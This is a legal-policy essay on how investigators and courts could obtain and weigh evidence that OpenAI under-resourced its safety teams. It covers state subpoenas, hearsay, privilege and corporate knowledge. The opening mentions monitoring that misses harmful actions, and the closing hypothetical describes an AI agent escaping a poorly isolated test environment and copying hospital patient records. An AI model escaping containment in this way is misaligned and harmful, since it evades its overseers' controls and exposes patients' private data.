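Reviewers have more trouble explaining why a control is weak. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 harmful actions past a company's monitoring system, and the system misses 40. The team that built it may have asked for six more engineers and been refused, or it may have had every engineer it wanted and designed the system badly. Or an executive may have chosen the monitoring model because it used less compute. The score would be the same in all three cases. Only the first and third suggest that the company under-resourced a control function, and the evaluator would have to see budget requests and internal messages to tell the cases apart.

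None of METR's 2026 reviews was designed to answer such questions. Under Amodei's pledge, evaluators check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. The pledge doesn't mention budgets or staffing. Evaluators who work in the building for months may still notice that a safety team is shrinking or that its warnings go unanswered, if they can read the relevant channels. They could publish what they saw only if their terms allowed it.

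Independence is even harder to observe, because reviewers deal mostly with the safety staff themselves. METR described the OpenAI researchers it met as forthcoming and collaborative. That is good evidence that they were willing to talk to outsiders in August, but METR had no chance to see what happened when they disagreed with an executive about a release.

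## What an investigation could obtain and how prosecutors would weigh it

An AI company can choose what to show an outside evaluator, but it must answer a valid subpoena or persuade a court to narrow it. OpenAI received at least five subpoenas from state governments in 2026. Only one is known to come from prosecutors investigating a crime. The demands in two of the subpoenas are public, and they don't cover how much money or compute any safety team had.

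### Florida's criminal investigation and lawsuit

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Prosecutors had read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

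Uthmeier was unsure whether this made the company liable. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) quotes him as saying his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". "Should have done what" sounds like negligence, which generally isn't enough to make someone guilty of aiding a murder. WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that in September he said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes. This suggests he has doubts about the existing law too. OpenAI says ChatGPT was not responsible for the shooting.

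*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists what prosecutors subpoenaed. Most of it is policies and training materials about users who threaten to hurt themselves or others. Prosecutors also demanded charts of OpenAI's senior managers and lists of ChatGPT staff, with departments and titles, for March 1, 2024, October 1, 2024, and April 17, 2025, the day of the shooting.

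Investigators could compare these lists to see who had left. The first two dates fall on either side of the Superalignment team's closure. But the lists would miss anyone who arrived in April 2024 and quit in August, and a list of staff "within ChatGPT" may leave out research teams. Florida probably wanted the names mainly to know whom to interview.

On June 1 the state also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman. It said then that the criminal investigation was continuing, and it does not appear to have charged the company since. OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, but a judge there sent it back to state court in September, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it has more safety measures in place, according to *Florida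 attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) in that suit alleges that the Superalignment team got 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute and that the company broke up two safety teams. It also alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024, for one week when the model needed months of testing, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time.

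The state took most of these allegations from the press, especially The New Yorker, so its complaint doesn't independently confirm those reports. Its lawyers claim personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and plead the rest "upon information and belief", which means they think it is true but can't vouch for it. They also made some mistakes. The complaint dates the computing pledge to 2022, a year too early, and omits that the pledge covered only compute already secured. A footnote says the rushed testing led Leike and Sutskever to leave, although neither gave that reason in his farewell.

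### The other inquiries

In June, New York's attorney general served a subpoena as part of a 42-state investigation of OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, lists its subjects, which include advertising, health data, minors and "internal company policies". The last item may or may not cover safety staffing. The Reuters story in the Miami Herald attributes the list to an unnamed source.

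California served its subpoena on September 29, as part of what *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had served one too. Both states had negotiated safety conditions with OpenAI before it restructured in October 2025, including the board committee's power to halt a release. They therefore have more reason than other states to ask for that committee's minutes.

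The Alabama Attorney General's Office published its subpoena to OpenAI in full. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests about the breach and OpenAI's testing. In request 8, the office tells OpenAI to identify everyone at the company who has raised a concern about the safety or security of "any model testing", and in request 9 it asks for all the related documents. Request 14 covers policies for safe testing and complaints that they were lacking.

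None of the 16 requests mentions budgets, staffing or compute, but they would still turn up some of that information. If a team leader wrote, "We can't test this safely without nine more people," the requests would cover the email because it raises a concern, but they might not cover a spreadsheet showing nine rejected positions. Request 8 has no date limit, so it also covers the staff who wanted more time for GPT-4o, though OpenAI could object that the request is too broad.

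In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can't bring criminal charges, but it can refer evidence to the Justice Department.

| Inquiry | Type | Latest known step | Questions about safety staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
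| Florida, university shooting | Criminal | Still open on June 1 | Staff lists for three dates |
| Florida, lawsuit | Civil | Injunction request, September 28 | Alleges underfunding and overruled staff |
| 42 states | Apparently civil | Subpoena, June 12 | Unknown |
| Alabama | Civil | Subpoena, August | Who raised concerns about testing |
| California | Apparently civil | Subpoena, September 29 | Unknown |
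| Delaware | Apparently civil | Subpoena, reported November 2 | Unknown |
| FTC | Civil | Reports around October 1 | Unknown |

Florida's prosecutors don't have to follow the ECCP, but they can use its questions. A federal criminal investigation could also be under way without the public knowing, because grand juries work in secret.

### Records that would settle the open questions

| Record | What it would show |
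| --- | --- |
| Compute requests, the replies and the scheduling logs | What each team asked for and got, and whether executives refused other teams as often |
| Budgets and hiring plans, including drafts | Who proposed a cut, and whether it hit safety staff harder than others |
| Minutes and papers of the board's safety committee | Whether directors saw a warning, and whether they ever delayed a release |
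| Release approvals, with the test results attached | What the person who approved the model knew that day |
| Exit interviews and earlier emails | Whether people complained before they had another job offer |

The scheduling logs are probably the most reliable of these, because the software that assigns chips to jobs writes them automatically. With the logs and a list of each team's members, an investigator could work out Superalignment's share of compute for every month it existed. People would still argue about which share OpenAI had promised. Minutes are less reliable, because lawyers often edit them and an entry like "the committee discussed safety" can describe a discussion of five minutes or three hours.

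A company can't withhold such records on the ground that they incriminate it, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination doesn't extend to corporations. But some records may no longer exist. Many companies delete chat messages after a set period, and a refusal from 2023 may survive only in someone's memory. Alabama's subpoena requires OpenAI to say who destroyed any missing document, when and why.

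### Sworn testimony from Musk's lawsuit

Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, produced sworn testimony from people who ran the company, which is rare in this field. Florida's complaint quotes some of it from news reports and a posted transcript. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified about a "toxic culture of lying", and Sutskever explained in his deposition why he came to accept Altman's return.

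None of the testimony Florida quotes is about a safety team's resources. Florida's lawyers had good reason to cite sworn evidence about the computing pledge if they knew of any, but they cited a magazine. This suggests that no such testimony had been widely reported by June, although the full transcripts and exhibits may contain some. The testimony came from a case about OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins, so neither side had much reason to ask how the company divided its chips among teams.

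McCauley's evidence could still matter if prosecutors needed to show that directors received unreliable information. She said the board was not confident that it was getting an honest account. Her statement would weaken any defense based on the old board's approval.

### How courts treat different kinds of evidence

Prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company can consider almost anything, including newspaper articles. A grand jury can indict on hearsay alone, as the Supreme Court held in *Costello v. United States* (1956), and a sentencing judge can use hearsay that seems reliable enough. The strict rules of evidence apply only at trial, so weak evidence about a compliance program can hurt a company more in the charging decision or at sentencing than in front of a jury.

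Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it says. Federal courts exclude it unless an exception applies, and Florida's rules are similar. Fortune's report on the Superalignment team has two layers of hearsay, because unnamed people made statements to a reporter, who then repeated them in the article. The defense can't cross-examine people it can't identify, so prosecutors would have to find the sources and have them testify. Finding them might not take long, since the team had about 25 people.

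Former employees' posts are usually hearsay too. Those employees can testify, but only about what they saw or heard themselves. A judge would probably let Leike describe a meeting at which an executive refused his request, but might stop him from describing the "safety culture" in OpenAI departments where he never worked. If the defense suggested that he made up his complaint after joining Anthropic, prosecutors could show that he had written the same thing before he had any reason to invent it.

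A current employee's memo is much easier to use as evidence than a statement made after the employee leaves. Under Rule 801(d)(2)(D) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an employee's statement about a matter within the scope of their job, made while employed there, is not hearsay when the other side offers it against the employer. Florida's complaint quotes an email in which Leike told the board that OpenAI put products and revenue first, "with alignment and safety coming third". His public posts made much the same criticism a day after he left. If prosecutors obtained the original email, they could probably offer it to a jury as proof of what it says, but they probably could not use the posts that way.

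A memo can also prove that someone received a warning, even if the memo was incorrect. If an engineer wrote that a test environment was unsafe but got the technical details wrong, the memo would still help show what the executive who read it knew.

A company can't use the rule to introduce its own staff's praise of its safety work, but it can offer routine business records and documents that show what an executive believed at the time.

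Prosecutors can use a company's public pledge against it because the pledge is the company's own statement. In a fraud case, they would offer the pledge as the alleged lie, not as evidence that what it says is true, and they would need other evidence of what the company intended.

Judges may also exclude evidence that is more inflammatory than useful. Evidence that 14 safety researchers left OpenAI in a year might persuade a jury that the company is reckless in general, which is a reason to exclude it from a trial about one false statement.

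### What privilege may shield

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to what ordinary employees tell company lawyers during an internal investigation. A related rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. OpenAI's interviews with staff after the Hugging Face breach may well be protected if lawyers ran them.

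Attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers, but not the facts in them. A failed test doesn't become privileged because someone copied a lawyer on the email. If a document has both a business and a legal purpose, the federal appeals court that covers California protects it only if the legal purpose was primary. Exit interviews by the human resources department and requests for chips would rarely qualify. The privilege also does not apply if the company used its lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud. A company that shows a privileged report to an outside evaluator will usually lose the privilege for that report.

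Alabama's subpoena requires a log of withheld documents that gives each one's type, date, author, recipients and subject, so investigators can learn something even from documents they can't read. For example, if the log listed a memo on "unfinished evaluations" from the head of testing to the general counsel, dated two days before a release, they would know whom to question.

The Justice Department tells its prosecutors not to ask companies to waive the privilege, but a company that wants credit for cooperating must still disclose the relevant facts. If OpenAI defended the October dismissals by pointing to its "thorough investigation", it might have to disclose the parts of the investigation it relied on.

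### From a weak safety team to a crime

Once prosecutors have usable evidence that a team was short of people or compute, they still have to connect it to an offense:

1. Identify the crime and the date on which it happened.
2. Work out which team or control should have prevented or caught it.
3. Show that this control was weak on that date.
4. Show that the weakness came from a decision, such as a refused request, and not from an honest mistake.
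5. Show who knew about it.
6. Look at the same control again on the date of the charging decision.

Much of the public evidence fails at the second step. More compute for the Superalignment team would have made no difference to the Florida shooting, because nobody on that team was reading the accused gunman's chats. The hurried testing of GPT-4o comes closer to passing that step, but the accused gunman is not among the five people Florida's complaint names as having used that model "to devastating effect".

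The Hugging Face breach is a better match. The employee warning that House Democrats cited came months earlier and was about the monitoring that failed. Prosecutors would still need a crime, and an accidental break-in probably isn't one.

The reasons for a refusal matter at the fourth step. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of companies that neglect safety in bad faith have refused their testing team something, and so have 50 percent of companies acting in good faith. A prosecutor who starts with a 20 percent suspicion of bad faith should raise it only to about 23 percent on learning of a refusal. But suppose the team had named the exact danger that later occurred, and executives refused without giving any reason. If 30 percent of bad-faith companies and 3 percent of good-faith companies have done that, the suspicion should rise to about 71 percent, which is still far from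 proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

Knowledge is often the hardest thing to prove against a large company, because different people know different things. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add up what several employees knew and attribute the total to the bank. Other courts have been reluctant to do this for crimes that require an intent to deceive. If a tester knew that a test was unfinished and an executive who didn't know told investors it was complete, the company may have committed no fraud. A memo from the tester to that executive would be evidence that the executive did know, so prosecutors care a great deal about who was sent such memos.

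The last step can help a company that was slow to act. Prosecutors have five years to charge most federal crimes, so they could bring charges over a 2026 offense as late as 2031, when the safety team may be three times as large, and they would give the company credit for that growth. At trial, the company might try to keep the expansion out of evidence, since courts generally don't let civil plaintiffs use later improvements to prove earlier fault. How far that rule applies in criminal cases is less settled.

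### Whether this punishes companies that write things down

A company with a large safety team will produce hundreds of documents about what could go wrong with its models, and prosecutors can use them against the company if something does go wrong. A company with no safety team has no such documents and would return an empty list in response to Alabama's request 8. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the safest policy is to employ few safety staff and have them discuss their concerns by phone rather than in writing.

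Some evidence supports this worry. For *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service hypothetical cases about car safety. They tended to punish a company more severely if it had weighed the cost of a repair against the lives the repair would save before deciding not to make it. But they were awarding damages in civil cases, and a prosecutor is less likely than a juror to be shocked that a company did the calculation.

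Having no records doesn't protect a company for long. Prosecutors ask how a company identified its risks, and failing to identify them counts against it. A developer that has to follow a safety framework under SB 53 can't operate legally without some records. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, executives who deliberately avoid learning something they strongly suspect can be treated as knowing it. Former staff can also testify that their manager told them not to put concerns in writing, which would probably hurt the company more with a jury than the concerns themselves.

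Records also protect companies, as Morgan Stanley's training records did. The harm usually comes from unanswered warnings, and answering them takes little effort compared with most safety work.

At a trial where knowledge is the main issue, a company that wrote down a danger and then honestly misjudged it may be worse off than one that never looked. Prosecutors can reduce that unfairness by giving companies credit for having looked when they decide whom to charge, but they don't have to.

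### The same breach at two companies

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each test their agents in 100 closed computer environments. In March, the testing team at each company reports that 20 of the environments can still reach the internet, and asks for four engineers to fix them. In August, each company tells investors that all its test environments are isolated. In September, an agent at each company escapes its test environment and copies patient records from a hospital. Prosecutors investigate both companies for defrauding investors.

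At Alder, the finance chief answered the request with "Not this quarter". There is no other record.

At Birch, the finance chief asked the team to rank the 20 environments by risk. She approved two engineers, shut down the 12 worst environments, and scheduled the other eight for repair by July. She wrote a one-page explanation that the other two engineers were protecting customer data. In July a technician marked all eight repairs as finished, but one had failed, and the agent escaped through that environment.

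Both statements to investors were false. Alder's finance chief knew about the problem in March, and if he approved the August statement, a jury could infer that he knew it was untrue. He might say he assumed someone had fixed it, but he has no evidence to support that. Birch's finance chief can produce the repair log. The log was wrong, but it shows what she had reason to believe, and the judge would probably admit it for that purpose. Without an intent to deceive, the fraud case against Birch is weak.

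The two companies' compliance programs also look different. At Birch, a warning changed what the company did within weeks, and the failure was one bad repair. Alder refused without giving a reason. It may have had the same good reason as Birch, that its engineers were busy protecting customers, but it would have to reconstruct that reason from memory after the breach, and prosecutors would give it less weight. If Alder were convicted and its finance chief were found to have condoned the fraud, his role would also raise the company's culpability score.

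If Birch's log had instead correctly shown in July that one environment was still open, and the finance chief had read it and approved the August statement anyway, Birch's records would be stronger evidence of fraud than anything at Alder. But she could have avoided the problem by changing "all" to "nearly all" in the statement, or by shutting down that environment.
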